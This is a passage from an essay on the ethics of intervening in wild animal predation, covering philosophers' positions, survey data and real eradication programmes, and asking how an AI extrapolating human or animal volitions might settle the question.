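Other philosophers go further than McMahan and argue that we have a duty to help wild animals. Oscar Horta, for example, rejects speciesism, the practice of giving a being's interests less weight because of its species. *The ethics of the ecology of fear against the nonspeciesist paradigm* (Horta, 2010) criticises plans to reintroduce wolves to places such as Scotland so that frightened deer will graze differently. Nobody would release wolves among humans to improve the vegetation, and Horta argues that if we took deer equally seriously,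 we would instead intervene in nature for the animals' benefit.

Catia Faria, another philosopher who defends intervention, argues that if we should rescue people from hunger, disease and attack when we can do so without unreasonable sacrifice, we should do the same for animals unless some relevant difference justifies abandoning them. She finds no such difference. Kyle Johannsen argued in a 2021 book that the duty to help is collective and begins with research. Nobody can yet help wild animals safely on a large scale, but societies could fund research into possible methods, such as gene editing.

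Neira (2023), in an essay for an Oxford prize in practical ethics, tests the intuition against intervening with a series of cases. A hyena is slowly eating an antelope trapped in branches. Anna could safely free the antelope, but the hyena might then starve. In the next version, Anna can also give the hyena a plant-based substitute identical to antelope meat, which the hyena will eat instead. Neira then replaces the antelope with a human, and Anna's help seems obligatory. Neira argues that if we reject speciesism, we should judge the antelope's case in much the same way.

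If the hyena gets a substitute for the antelope, an AI looking for agreement would also free the antelope, provided that the hyena, like the lion in the earlier examples, wants only food. Without a substitute, the AI would need the hyena's consent. Someone who weighs harms might free the antelope anyway, since a hyena that loses one meal can often find another.

Horta's work also suggests that lions and zebras may be the wrong animals to start with. Most animals belong to species that produce huge numbers of young, nearly all of which soon die. If these young are sentient, their deaths make up a large part of the harm in nature. Some starve or freeze without any predator benefiting, so helping them need not mean taking sides against a predator. But if all the young survived, they would soon compete for the same food.

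### Predators that violate no rights

The American philosopher Carl Cohen used predation to argue that animals have no rights. In his example, a lioness is about to kill a baby zebra. If the zebra had a right to life, he argued, we would have a duty to protect it when we could, as we would protect a human baby. Cohen thought we obviously have no such duty, so he concluded that the zebra has no right to life.

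Tom Regan argued in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983) that every animal with a life that can go well or badly for it has the same right to respectful treatment as a human. But he thought only a moral agent, a being that can guide its behaviour by moral principles, can violate that right. A lion is not a moral agent, so it harms the zebra without wronging it. Regan thought wildlife managers should keep human hunters away and otherwise let animals be.

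This view also strongly protects the lion, which has rights too and has done nothing to forfeit them. A person who starved it to protect zebras would be a moral agent deliberately harming an innocent animal, which looks much more like a rights violation than anything the lion does.

Simmons (2009), in *Animals, Predators, the Right to Life, and the Duty to Save Lives*, agrees that animals have a right to life but thinks Regan's answer misses Cohen's point. A lioness that attacks a human baby is not a moral agent, but we should still save the baby, so whether the attacker is to blame seems irrelevant to whether the victim needs help.

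Regan later answered that wild animals are competent to look after themselves and children are not, so we respect a zebra by leaving it to use its own abilities. Simmons replies that most human adults are competent too, and we would still rescue a human adult from a lion. McMahan adds that in some species only about 1% of the young survive to adulthood, which is weak evidence of competence. Regan's claim is more plausible for an adult zebra on an ordinary day than for a foal that a lion has already caught.

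Ebert and Machan, in *Innocent Threats and the Moral Problem of Carnivorous Animals* (2012), find a similar weakness in Regan's treatment of humans who endanger others through no fault of their own. His theory can imply that we must not help the person in danger, which Regan didn't believe. We could avoid this by accepting that beings without moral understanding can violate rights, but then a lion violates the zebra's rights and predation is a matter of justice after all.

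Simmons's own reason for leaving predators alone is ecological. A right to life includes a right not to be killed, but our duty to save lives also depends on the consequences. If ten people are drowning in one lake and one in another, we may have to leave the one, even though that person still has a right to life. Simmons thinks protecting prey on a large scale would wreck ecosystems, while protecting humans does not, because few predators depend on eating us. He accepts that if someone found a safe way to save wild animals, we would probably have a duty to use it.

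An AI that followed Regan would have to avoid violating the animals' rights itself, rather than try to satisfy as many of their wants as possible. It could not let the lions starve to protect the zebras. It could more easily justify offering the lions other food, although fencing the lions in might also fail to respect them.

Regan excuses the lion because it cannot reason about right and wrong, but an AI that extrapolates a lion far enough gives its model of the lion that ability. If the extrapolated lion still wanted to kill zebras, it would be a moral agent wanting to violate their rights. *The Predation and Procreation Problems* (Bruers, 2015) raises a similar case, in which dolphins become slightly more intelligent and acquire a full morality. Bruers's intuition is that they may still eat fish to survive, so something other than a lack of moral understanding must make it permissible.

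### Duties that depend on a relationship

In *Against the View That We Are Normally Required to Assist Wild Animals* (2015), the philosopher Clare Palmer grants that wild animals matter morally but denies that we normally have to help them. She distinguishes harming an animal, which makes it worse off than it would have been without us, from failing to help it, which leaves it as it would have been. On her view, we owe it to every sentient animal not to harm it, but we owe help only to those with which we have a certain kind of relationship.

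Parents have special duties to a child because they brought a dependent being into the world. Similarly, people who breed dogs or cattle to depend on humans acquire a duty to care for them. Palmer extends such duties to distant humans, since trade and politics connect nearly everyone and some people benefit from arrangements that hurt others. Truly wild animals have no such connection with us, so we may pull a deer out of a snowdrift or save it from a wolf, but we do nothing wrong if we don't.

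Palmer thinks our ignorance of ecology is a poor basis for a general policy, and her argument does not rely on it. She thinks people could probably reduce suffering now by vaccinating animals against very painful diseases or giving contraceptives to some fast-growing populations. If we have no duty to do these things, the reason in her view must be something other than ignorance.

Faria objects that this makes help for humans depend on the wrong facts. Suppose an earthquake injures people on an island that has never had contact with the rest of the world. Most of us would think we should help them if we easily could, even though we have no history with them. Palmer might accept that her view doesn't require us to help these imaginary islanders, since she thinks real humans are nearly all connected, but this is an uncomfortable result.

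Climate change may also give us a connection with most wild animals. Palmer acknowledges this but thinks any resulting duties would be weaker than those we owe to animals we have bred, because the damage is less deliberate and harder to trace. O'Brien (2023), in *On Our Moral Entanglements with Wild Animals*, takes up the same question in response to the philosopher Josh Milburn, who follows Palmer in basing duties to help on relationships. On this view, the more wild animals humans affect, the more of them have a claim to our help.

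Another critic thinks Palmer permits too much. MacClellan (2013), in *What the Wild Things Are*, points out that people who accept her view have no duty to eliminate predators and redesign nature but may still be free to do so. Palmer's rule against harm would limit how they did it, since starving or sterilising a lion makes it worse off.

If an AI adopted this view, it would not have to feed the lions and protect the zebras, though it might be allowed to. But once it began, it would create the kind of dependence that Palmer thinks gives rise to duties. Lions that had been fed for generations might no longer be able to hunt, and the AI would then owe them food. Palmer's view therefore gives the designers a reason to think carefully before they start, but no guidance on which animal to favour.

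This view could not come from what the animals want either. An antelope trapped under fallen branches needs help just as much whether a human or the wind brought them down. It has no reason to want help only from those who caused its trouble.

### Wild animals as sovereign communities

In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka, a writer and a political philosopher in Canada, treat animals as members of political communities, a view they defend in *A Defense of Animal Citizens and Sovereigns* (2013). In their theory, domesticated animals are fellow citizens of human societies, and animals that live among us without being part of our society, such as city pigeons, have some of the rights of resident foreigners. They also argue that wild animals belong to their own communities, which have a sovereign right to the territory they live on.

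This theory would require humans to stop expanding into wild land, end pollution there and pay for damage that crosses its border. Donaldson and Kymlicka reject the alternative of giving every animal a right to move anywhere, which would be useless to a fish that can live only on one kind of reef. They compare wild animals with indigenous peoples, who lost their land to outsiders with plausible-sounding reasons for moving in.

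They also explain why wild animals should not have the same health care as dogs. To provide it, we would have to take away their freedom by trapping them, controlling their food and training them out of risky behaviour. Humans may still help after a natural disaster or during a plague, if they can do it without taking over. This is close to the emergency first aid that Yudkowsky guessed people would want from an AI.

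Lions and gazelles may not form a community at all. In his 2013 reply, *Zoopolis, Interventions and the State of Nature*, Horta argues that most wild animals don't form communities of the kind Donaldson and Kymlicka describe. He compares their situation to a failed state or a humanitarian catastrophe, where respect for sovereignty is no reason to withhold help. McMahan makes a similar comparison with the 1994 Rwandan genocide. Outsiders may have good reason to let a people settle its own disputes, but not when one group within it is killing another.

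Human members of a community can also argue, vote or leave, whereas a zebra can run from a lion but can't propose a different arrangement. Donaldson and Kymlicka's case is strongest on what humans would do to wild animals if they took charge, and weaker on why a zebra should accept being hunted by lions.

An AI might be able to derive part of this theory from the animals' own wants. If humans turned a grassland into a car park, the lions, zebras and botflies would all lose their homes, and they would all object, as they would to an asteroid. So the animals could agree on a border that kept humans out, but not on letting lions hunt inside it, because the zebras would welcome outside protection from the lions.

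### Admiring predation and lamenting it

Holmes Rolston III, an American environmental philosopher, saw predation as part of what makes nature valuable. Zebras are fast and alert because lions hunted their ancestors, and lions are strong and patient because their prey often escaped. On this view, we can't consistently admire the animals and wish away the process that made them. Rolston would rescue a child from a bear, but he wouldn't rescue a fawn, because he thought the child belonged to human culture, which has its own moral rules, and the fawn did not.

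The philosopher Ned Hettinger, who defends Rolston on this point, wrote that activists who oppose predation are opposing nature. In *Animal Beauty, Ethics, and Environmental Preservation* (2010), he counts the prey's pain and death as important disvalues, but also finds a tragic beauty in predation that we can appropriately appreciate.

McMahan replies by imagining an island with a healthy ecosystem. Someone moves all its sentient animals somewhere they live just as well and upset nothing, and nobody ever visits the island again. Without its animals, the island slowly becomes barren. McMahan allows that this may be bad in some way, but not very bad. If a government could either save the island's ecosystem or spare thousands of patients some brief but intense pain, he thinks it should help the patients. Rolston's supporters would presumably value the island more, and it is hard to see what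 further fact could settle the disagreement.

Bruers (2015) tries to explain, without appealing to beauty, why predation might be acceptable. He proposes that a harmful behaviour is permissible if it is natural (it arose through blind evolution), normal (it is common) and necessary (the animals need it to survive). Lions' hunting meets all three conditions, but human meat-eating is not necessary, since most people can live well without meat. Bruers connects the rule to the value of biodiversity, because prohibiting all such behaviour would eliminate much of the variety of life.

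The rule applies only while predation is necessary. In a footnote, Bruers accepts a duty to intervene once predators can have healthy vegan food, and he later co-wrote the proposal to turn predators into plant-eaters. He also allows that people must weigh biodiversity against well-being and could decide democratically that biodiversity has no value of its own.

*An Environmentalist's Lament on Predation* (Raterman, 2008) takes a position between admiring predation and trying to end it. After watching hunts in the Serengeti, Raterman argues that predation is lamentable, and so a world in which no animal needed to kill would be better in some way. Raterman's four reasons are that prey often suffer, that they lose the chance to satisfy their other desires, that anyone who relishes or shrugs off such suffering is unlikely to be properly sensitive to hardship elsewhere, and that a compassionate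 and gentle person would feel sorry for the victim.

Raterman answers Rolston with the example of a woman who became wise and strong by overcoming a drug addiction. Her friends can admire her character and still wish she had never been an addict. In the same way, we can admire a zebra's speed without being glad of the lions that produced it.

Raterman still thinks we should usually leave predators alone. Intervening is expensive and often has bad side effects. The economist Tyler Cowen points out that this isn't true in every case, since releasing one fewer wolf into a park costs nothing and hardly affects the ecosystem. But Raterman's main reason is that regretting something doesn't oblige us to prevent it. A parent may regret an adult son's choice of fiancée but say nothing, out of respect for his autonomy. Something like respect for nature's autonomy could similarly be a reason not to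 intervene.

The comparison is not very close, because the son chose his fiancée and the zebra did not choose the lion. If we respect the lion's autonomy by standing aside, the zebra is harmed. Still, the distinction is useful for an AI, which could judge a world of well-fed lions and safe zebras better than nature as it is and yet need some further authority before bringing that world about. McMahan, by contrast, treats the better outcome as itself a reason to act.

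### Nussbaum and the tiger's ball

The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum judges an animal's life by whether it can do what matters for its kind, such as moving freely, playing and forming attachments. Hunting seems to be one of these things for a tiger. In her 2006 book *Frontiers of Justice*, she argues that killing small animals has no value in itself, but that a tiger that can't use its predatory abilities at all may suffer from frustration. She describes a zoo that gave its tiger a large ball on a rope to attack in place of a gazelle.

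Nussbaum also holds that a painful death is as bad for a gazelle whether a tiger or a human causes it, and that we have similar reasons to prevent both if we can avoid doing greater harm. In *Justice for Animals* (2023), she argues that humans now affect every part of the land, sea and air, so our responsibility extends to wild animals everywhere. She regards the suffering of prey as a real problem and criticises tourists who treat it as entertainment. But she is cautious about ending predation on a large scale, because we understand too little about what would follow.

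Nussbaum divides the tiger's hunting in the same way as someone who asks whether a lion wants the zebra dead or only wants the chase. The AI would ask which of these the lion wanted. Nussbaum instead decides which of the tiger's activities are worth protecting, so even a tiger that truly wanted to kill would not gain a claim to do so. This gives the prey more security than the tiger's wants could, but it relies on Nussbaum's judgement of what a good tiger life is.

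### What the animals' wants can support

McMahan's second step is that suffering gives everyone a reason to prevent it. An AI would not need to take this principle from McMahan if it could find it in the animals' own wants. He cites the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who wrote that a sufferer's immediate attitude is that the experience should not go on, "*whoever* is having it". If that is true of animals, a zebra in pain already wants something that isn't about itself, and so does a lion with an infected wound. They would share an aim even if the lion were never given the ability to reason about ethics.

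But zebras often go back to grazing soon after a lion kills one of the herd, so they show little sign of this wider aim. Thinking that a pain would be just as bad in someone else seems to require reflecting on it, as Nagel did. Even if the animals shared the aim, the AI would still have to compare one animal's suffering with another's.

The case for leaving nature alone has a similar gap. An AI that did nothing because the animals' wants didn't cohere would behave like one that followed Regan or Donaldson and Kymlicka, but for a different reason. The difference would matter once their wants did cohere, for example if the lion would happily eat substitute meat and all the other animals would benefit. An AI that was waiting for agreement would then act, while one that highly valued natural predation, as Rolston did, would still refuse. Donaldson and Kymlicka might allow an AI to act, since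 a community can invite outsiders in, but they would want to be sure that the animals kept control of their lives.

Weighing harms and seeking agreement also fail in different ways. Someone who weighs harms can always reach a decision, but if they misjudge what a botfly or a zebra feels, they could do something terrible to it. Requiring agreement protects each animal against such mistakes, but it also protects the lion's present advantage as long as the baseline is nature.

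Some of the philosophers' disagreement would probably disappear if they knew more. McMahan would not end predation if doing so caused a worse disaster, and Simmons and Bruers would accept a duty to intervene if people could do it safely and feed the predators. These three differ largely over ecology and technology, and Yudkowsky expected the same of many human disputes. Palmer, Rolston and Hettinger would change their minds less easily, because their views don't depend on intervention going wrong. All six have thought about the question for years with much the same facts available, and they still disagree. An AI that gave a lion and a zebra the same knowledge and many more years to think therefore could not assume the two would agree.

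## Leaving the decision to human volitions

If an AI extrapolated only humans, it would work out what the extrapolated humans wanted for lions, zebras and botflies. The animals would have no vote, so a lion and a zebra would not need to agree. The AI might still model a lion's mind, because someone who cares about lions will want to know whether a lion with plenty of meat would miss hunting. But the lion's wants would influence the AI only as far as some human cared about them.

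Unlike lions, people can weigh the interests of both animals. In the invented example, the lion that wants the hunt would block F, the outcome with safe zebras and meat grown without animals. A person who cared about both animals would probably choose F, since the zebra gains five points and the lion loses two, but that choice depends on comparing the two animals' scores.

### Reasons for a human base

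One argument for leaving animals out is that wrongly excluding them is easier to correct than wrongly including them. If the designers give every mammal a vote and this turns out to be wrong, the error may be permanent, because the mammals can vote to keep their votes. If animals do deserve a say but the designers start with only humans, the extrapolated humans can notice this and add the animals. Yudkowsky would leave the status of chimpanzees to a later decision of this kind.

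Arbital adds that if nearly everyone would exclude mammals after thinking it through, including them was never right. This follows from Yudkowsky's theory that what is right, for us, is what we would want after such thought. Someone who thinks a zebra's pain is bad whatever humans conclude has no reason to accept this argument.

Another argument is that giving animals votes would be unfair to people who may not care about animals even after extrapolation. If programmers who do care give animals votes, they in effect add votes to their own side. Arbital proposes that people who care use part of their own influence to protect animals, as they would for anything else they wanted and others didn't.

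Arbital also warns about animals' weird preferences, but it admits that this warning and the argument from mistakes would equally justify extrapolating only the project's contributors. Including the rest of humanity could also be a mistake, and other people might want something horrible. The case for including all humans but no other animals therefore depends mostly on fairness and on who is in a position to object. Other mammals don't sponsor the project, allow it to go ahead, or get angry with people who seem to be taking over the world.

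Infants don't do these things either, yet Arbital includes them. It gives several reasons: ignoring powerless living people seems unkind, infants will live in the future that the AI shapes, their relatives might take offence, and "everyone alive" is a simple rule. Lions will live in that future too. The possible offence to relatives and the simplicity of the rule do distinguish a baby from a lion cub, but they seem weak reasons for giving the baby a say over its own life and the cub none.

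### Moret's replies

Moret answers the argument from mistakes by pointing out that uncertainty counts in the animals' favour. If a creature might be able to suffer, our actions might harm it, and some chance of harm is worse than none. This is a good reason to take the creature seriously, but the worry about permanence remains. If the designers included wasps and later learned that wasps feel nothing, they might be unable to remove them.

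Leaving animals out could be just as permanent. People who gained from using animals might decline to add them, and Yudkowsky worried that a selfish majority might rewrite the procedure to include only its own members.

On fairness, Moret appeals to the democratic principle that everyone whose interests a decision affects has a claim to a say in it. A superintelligence would affect lions at least as much as people. Moret also imagines that someone long ago had fixed the base by what seemed acceptable then and left out many powerless humans. An appeal to simplicity would favor a base of one person over a base of all humans.

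Moret has a further reply to the claim that human concern will protect animals well enough. If keeping animals out of the base matters, it must be because including them would change what the AI does. So the AI would not treat animals equally well whether or not they were included.

This argument is persuasive for farmed animals, whose main conflict is with humans. A pig's vote would count against its confinement, and the people who would otherwise speak for the pig include those who eat it. Moret thinks factory farming should lower our confidence in human concern, much as we would have less trust in an extrapolation base made up only of men if men had kept women in such conditions. With lions and zebras, however, counting the animals' votes could change what the AI does without improving it, because the lion's vote would oppose the zebra's. The zebra might do better with a human judge who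 had no stake in the hunt, provided that the judge cared about it.

It is hard to predict whether extrapolated humans would care about animals. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that people's preferences already include animals' well-being, so an AI with less short-sighted plans might treat animals well enough. *I used to think aligned ASI would be good for all sentient*, an online essay about artificial superintelligence (ASI), is less hopeful. It argues that if people rely on AI to work out how to align later AI, nobody knows what solution the AI would find, so there is little basis for predicting whether that solution would be good for animals.

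### Moral standing or cooperation

The LessWrong post *Moral Alignment* started a dispute over what a base is for. It proposes that AI should be a positive force for all sentient beings. Its author had long assumed that an AI aligned with humans would benefit animals, but came to worry that it might ignore factory-farmed animals, shrimp and insects because many people do.

In the comments, one reader called the human-only base the one serious problem with CEV. Another replied that this confused morality with game theory, because the base consists of those whose cooperation the project needs. On this view, each person would prefer the AI to follow their own values alone, but they agree to share control because the alternative is a fight. Nobody needs a zebra's cooperation to build an AI, so the zebra gets no share, although people who love zebras can use their own share to help it.

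Supporters of this view think people could agree on one vote for each living human because the rule is so obvious. If vegans insist on adding animals, they argue, others may insist on adding God, trees or their own ancestors, and no agreement will be reached. Moret's worry about a backlash gives this argument some support.

But if people get a vote because their cooperation is needed, the number of votes they get should also depend on how much it is needed. Heads of state and the staff of AI companies could do far more to stop such a project than a farmer could, and a baby could do nothing. One commenter thought that a few powerful people would probably negotiate an unequal arrangement. According to a similar comment on Arbital, the natural way to prevent conflict is to give each individual enough influence that they have no reason to break away, and equal votes would greatly reduce the influence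 of researchers, investors and regulators.

Giving babies and billionaires equal votes therefore seems to depend partly on a belief about who matters and partly on who could cause trouble. Anyone who holds that belief for moral reasons has to explain why it covers only humans. They might answer that equality among humans is the only such rule with any chance of being widely accepted. That may be true now, but it would be a fact about people's present attitudes.

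One commenter in this dispute asked whether a base of half humans and half spiders would be better than one of humans alone, given that spiders might value a future full of prey dissolving in their webs. The reader who had objected to the human-only base said no. That reader wanted to add only beings with roughly human intelligence, which would leave out lions and zebras, and agreed that predators, prey and parasites were a strong objection to including everything.

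### What a determined minority could do

Arbital argues that animals don't need votes because strong wishes can counter weaker ones held by more people, so a few people who care a great deal about animals could protect them. It argues that few people would gain much from hurting animals once a superintelligence could give them whatever else they wanted.

Leaving the decision to human volitions works best for farming. If an AI can supply cheap meat without animals, shoppers lose very little when factory farms close, and presumably few people would miss the farms themselves. A small minority who feel strongly about pigs could then prevail.

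Predation is different because many people value wild lions without wanting any zebra to suffer. They want lions to keep hunting, or want humans to leave wild places alone, and some feel this strongly. A minority that wanted to stop the AI from redesigning the savanna could use the same argument as the minority that wanted to save the zebras.

Suppose ten people out of a hundred strongly want the AI to end predation, and another ten want just as strongly for it to leave nature alone. The two groups cancel out, and the mild opinions of the other eighty decide the outcome. Ending predation also needs more agreement than leaving nature alone, because the AI would have to act rather than refrain from acting. This rule makes it easier for a minority to stop people from building a slaughterhouse, but harder for a minority to stop lions from hunting.

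People who love wild nature and people who care about suffering might reach a compromise. The first group may care much more about lions than about botflies, and the second may accept the removal of some parasites as a start. Both groups would then get something they want. Zebras would have fewer botfly larvae in their stomachs but would still face the same number of lions, and neither the zebras nor the botflies would have had a say in the decision.

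### Surveys about intervening in nature

The most careful survey work on this subject is Sleegers, Moss and colleagues' *Measuring Wild Animal Welfare Attitudes* (2025). They developed a questionnaire over several studies and gave the final version to 830 people in the UK in March 2023. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), respondents averaged 5.38 on caring about wild animals that suffer from natural causes, but only 4.32, just above the midpoint, on whether humans should intervene.

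Support depended heavily on the method:

| Way of helping wild animals | Average support |
|---|---|
| Help in natural disasters | 6.39 |
| Monitor and rescue | 6.00 |
| Vaccinate and heal | 5.65 |
| Provide for basic needs | 5.55 |
| Conduct research | 4.51 |
| Control fertility | 4.02 |
| Genetic manipulation | 2.64 |

The most popular measures resemble the emergency first aid that Yudkowsky guessed people would want from an AI. The least popular is genetic modification, the kind of measure that would turn lions into plant-eaters. In one of the project's surveys, 70% of respondents opposed genetically modifying wild animals to improve their welfare or that of other wild animals, and 14% supported it.

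One statement about intervening was that humans should try to protect wild animals from "natural threats such as predators and disease". Someone who would vaccinate lions but never stop them from hunting has no good way to answer this, so we can't tell from the scores how many people want to protect prey from predators. The sample also did not represent the whole country. It was about 62% female, and women scored higher than men on both caring and intervening.

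*Wild Animal Suffering*, by Faunalytics, an organisation that summarises research for animal advocates, describes an American study that asked about predators more directly. 1,371 people recruited online rated three proposals from 1 to 5. One was to take steps against wild animals' suffering, even if this meant significant changes to nature. Another was to redesign habitats to reduce disease and predation, even if some species disappeared. The third was to remove or reduce predators and manage prey numbers directly.

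The general proposal began with the most support, and the two specific ones with relatively little. Everybody then read a paragraph in favour of helping wild animals and answered again. Support for the specific proposals rose by roughly 10% when the paragraph referred to stewardship or active participation, and by about 5% when it referred to intervention. Support for the general proposal fell in every group, by nearly 20% among those who had read about intervention. If one paragraph can change people's answers this much, and in both directions, those answers are poor evidence of what people would think after years of reflection.

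There is also some evidence of strong opposition. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Does Animal Advocacy Messaging Influence Support for Policies Affecting Wild-animal Suffering?* reports a 2016 survey of 612 people, whose average answer to questions about destroying habitat was close to "somewhat oppose". These questions also had among the highest ratios of "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". Destroying habitat is much harsher than feeding lions, so these results may exaggerate the opposition to gentler plans.

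*Cross-national insights into moral expansiveness* (2025) found that at least 25% of participants valued nature over humans, while about 35% valued humans over nature. If a quarter of humanity ranks nature above people, an AI might well find that at least a tenth of humanity would strongly oppose redesigning nature, even though a person can value nature highly and still want to help zebras.

Some opponents of intervening in predation are experts. In *Preserving predation*, Hampton, Newsome and colleagues (2025) discuss wildlife managers who have given veterinary treatment to animals injured by predators. The researchers accept that the injuries can distress people, but they regard predation as an essential ecological process and see no strong ethical justification for interfering with it. They study wild animals for a living, so they have probably thought about how prey die and still hold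 this view.

### Screwworms and guinea worms

How governments treat animals may be better evidence of what people want than survey answers, because government programmes cost money and kill animals. People have tried hardest to eliminate parasites that attack humans or their livestock.

The New World screwworm is a fly that lays its eggs in the wounds of warm-blooded animals, including the navels of newborns. The larvae eat living flesh, and an untreated animal can die within two weeks. From the 1950s the US government bred huge numbers of the flies, sterilised them with radiation and released them. A female usually mates only once, so one that mates with a sterile male leaves no young. The campaign cleared the fly from the United States and Mexico, and by 2006 had pushed it back to the southern end of Panama. Cases in Panama then rose from about 25 a year to more than 6,500 in 2023, Mexico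 found the fly again in November 2024, and by September 2025 it was within 70 miles of Texas.

The main stated reason for the campaign was the cost to ranchers, which the US Department of Agriculture has put at about $900 million a year. Wild animals benefited too, and Texas had many more deer afterwards, but nobody set up the campaign for their sake. When the fly reached the Florida Keys in 2016, officials did treat wild deer. Those deer belonged to an endangered subspecies, so they were trying to save the herd as well as spare each animal pain.

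Gene editing might make it possible to wipe out the screwworm everywhere. In a 2025 paper in *Science*, Gregory Kaebnick and colleagues, including Clare Palmer, asked whether people should ever deliberately make a species extinct. They considered the screwworm, a mosquito that carries malaria, and invasive rodents. They counted the suffering screwworms cause animals as one reason to eradicate them, and concluded that deliberate extinction might be acceptable, but only extremely rarely. The biologist Kevin Esvelt, who helped invent gene drives, has gone further and argued for removing the screwworm from South America, partly for the sake of wild animals.

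From the beginning, a stated reason for the campaign to eradicate guinea worms was the suffering they cause people. There were about 3.5 million human cases a year in the mid-1980s and 15 in 2024. That year, health workers also found more than 600 infected animals, most of them dogs. The World Health Organization will not declare the disease eradicated until animals are free of it too, so villagers tie up infected dogs to keep them away from water. The dogs benefit if the worm disappears, but the campaign tracks their infections mainly because dogs can pass the worm back to people.

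Hardly anyone objects on the guinea worm's behalf, but some biologists want to conserve parasites in general. In 2020 Colin Carlson and colleagues published a global plan for doing so, because parasites make up a large share of all species and affect how ecosystems work. Even a deal among humans to remove the zebra's botflies might therefore meet some strong opposition.

### Stoats and owls

In 2016 New Zealand set a goal of eradicating its most harmful introduced predators by 2050. Faunalytics' *What Trade-Offs Will The Public Accept In Predator Control Debates?* lists rats, possums, weasels, stoats and ferrets among the targets, and in November 2025 the government added feral cats. By a common estimate, introduced predators kill about 25 million native birds a year. Many of these birds evolved without mammalian predators, and some, like the kiwi, cannot fly.

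The plan's stated aim is to save native species, not to take the prey's side, and it has little to do with the birds' pain. It leaves New Zealand's native falcon free to kill small birds, and the kiwi free to eat worms and insects. The programme has also continued despite the suffering of the predators it kills. Some of the poisons take days to kill a rat. Faunalytics notes that the most effective methods of eradication often cause significant pain, and that few surveys have asked the public about such trade-offs.

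American wildlife officials have made a similar choice between two owl species. Barred owls spread from eastern North America to the west coast during the twentieth century. There they compete with the smaller northern spotted owl for food and nesting places. In August 2024 the US Fish and Wildlife Service approved a plan to shoot up to about 450,000 barred owls over thirty years. In an earlier experiment, researchers removed about 2,500 barred owls from several forests. The spotted owl population there stayed nearly stable, while it declined by about 12% a year in comparable forests where barred owls were not removed.

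The Service's reason was that the northern spotted owl might die out. It did not argue that spotted owls suffer more than barred owls, and for a long time the plan will kill many more owls than it saves. Concern about suffering influenced only the method, since the plan calls for trained shooters who can kill the birds quickly. Before the experiment began, the Service hired the ethicist William Lynn to lead discussions among people on different sides. Animal welfare groups still sued over the later plan, and in October 2025 the US Senate voted 72 to 25 against an attempt to stop it.

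In both programmes, people gave less weight to an individual animal if its species was common or had come from somewhere else. A stoat's or an owl's own wants would include no such weighting. A stoat in New Zealand wants food as much as one in Scotland does, and a barred owl presumably doesn't know that its ancestors lived further east.

If extrapolated humans decided as people have so far, the AI would probably remove the parasites that harm people and cattle, and leave native lions to hunt native zebras. The zebra's botflies are a less clear case. They harm neither people nor farm animals, and no government has tried to eradicate a parasite only to make wild animals' lives better. People might let the AI do it if it cost nothing, but their past choices give little reason to expect them to insist on it.

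### Present choices and extrapolated ones

None of these governments could have chosen anything like F. New Zealand had no way to feed every stoat and also protect every kiwi, so its choice to kill stoats doesn't mean that its people would prefer dead stoats to harmless ones. Officials and legislators also made these decisions with budgets and endangered species laws to consider. An AI would estimate what billions of people would want if such limits were much looser.

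Some of the survey results hint at how opinions might change with more knowledge. Sleegers and colleagues found that people who thought helping wild animals was impossible or likely to fail were less willing to intervene (a correlation of −0.35). A superintelligence that could show them a safe method might remove much of that doubt. People also tended to believe that wild animals live pleasant lives (an average score of 5.05), and those who held this belief were slightly more willing to intervene (a correlation of 0.18). Correcting the belief might therefore not increase support for intervention, although advocates often expect it to.

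Caring more about wild animals might not settle the question either. People who cared more were more likely to support rescues and vaccines, but no more likely to support genetic manipulation (correlation 0.01) or fertility control (−0.02). The data come from different people at one moment, so they can't show how one person's views might change after a hundred years of learning more.

Human opinion can change in predators' favour, as it did with the wolves of Yellowstone. By 1926 government staff had killed them off, partly to protect elk and other game. Over the following decades, ecologists learned more about what wolves do, and many Americans came to admire them. Few of these people had come to care less about elk, but they knew more and had thought longer by the time the government brought wolves back in 1995.

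Knowledge of what animals feel might have the opposite effect. An extrapolated human could know exactly what a zebra foal feels when a lion catches it and what a lion cub feels when it starves, which nobody making today's decisions has known. This knowledge might lead people to agree on F, or it might leave those who love wild nature and those who pity the foal as divided as they are now, but with a better understanding of what the other side would have them give up.
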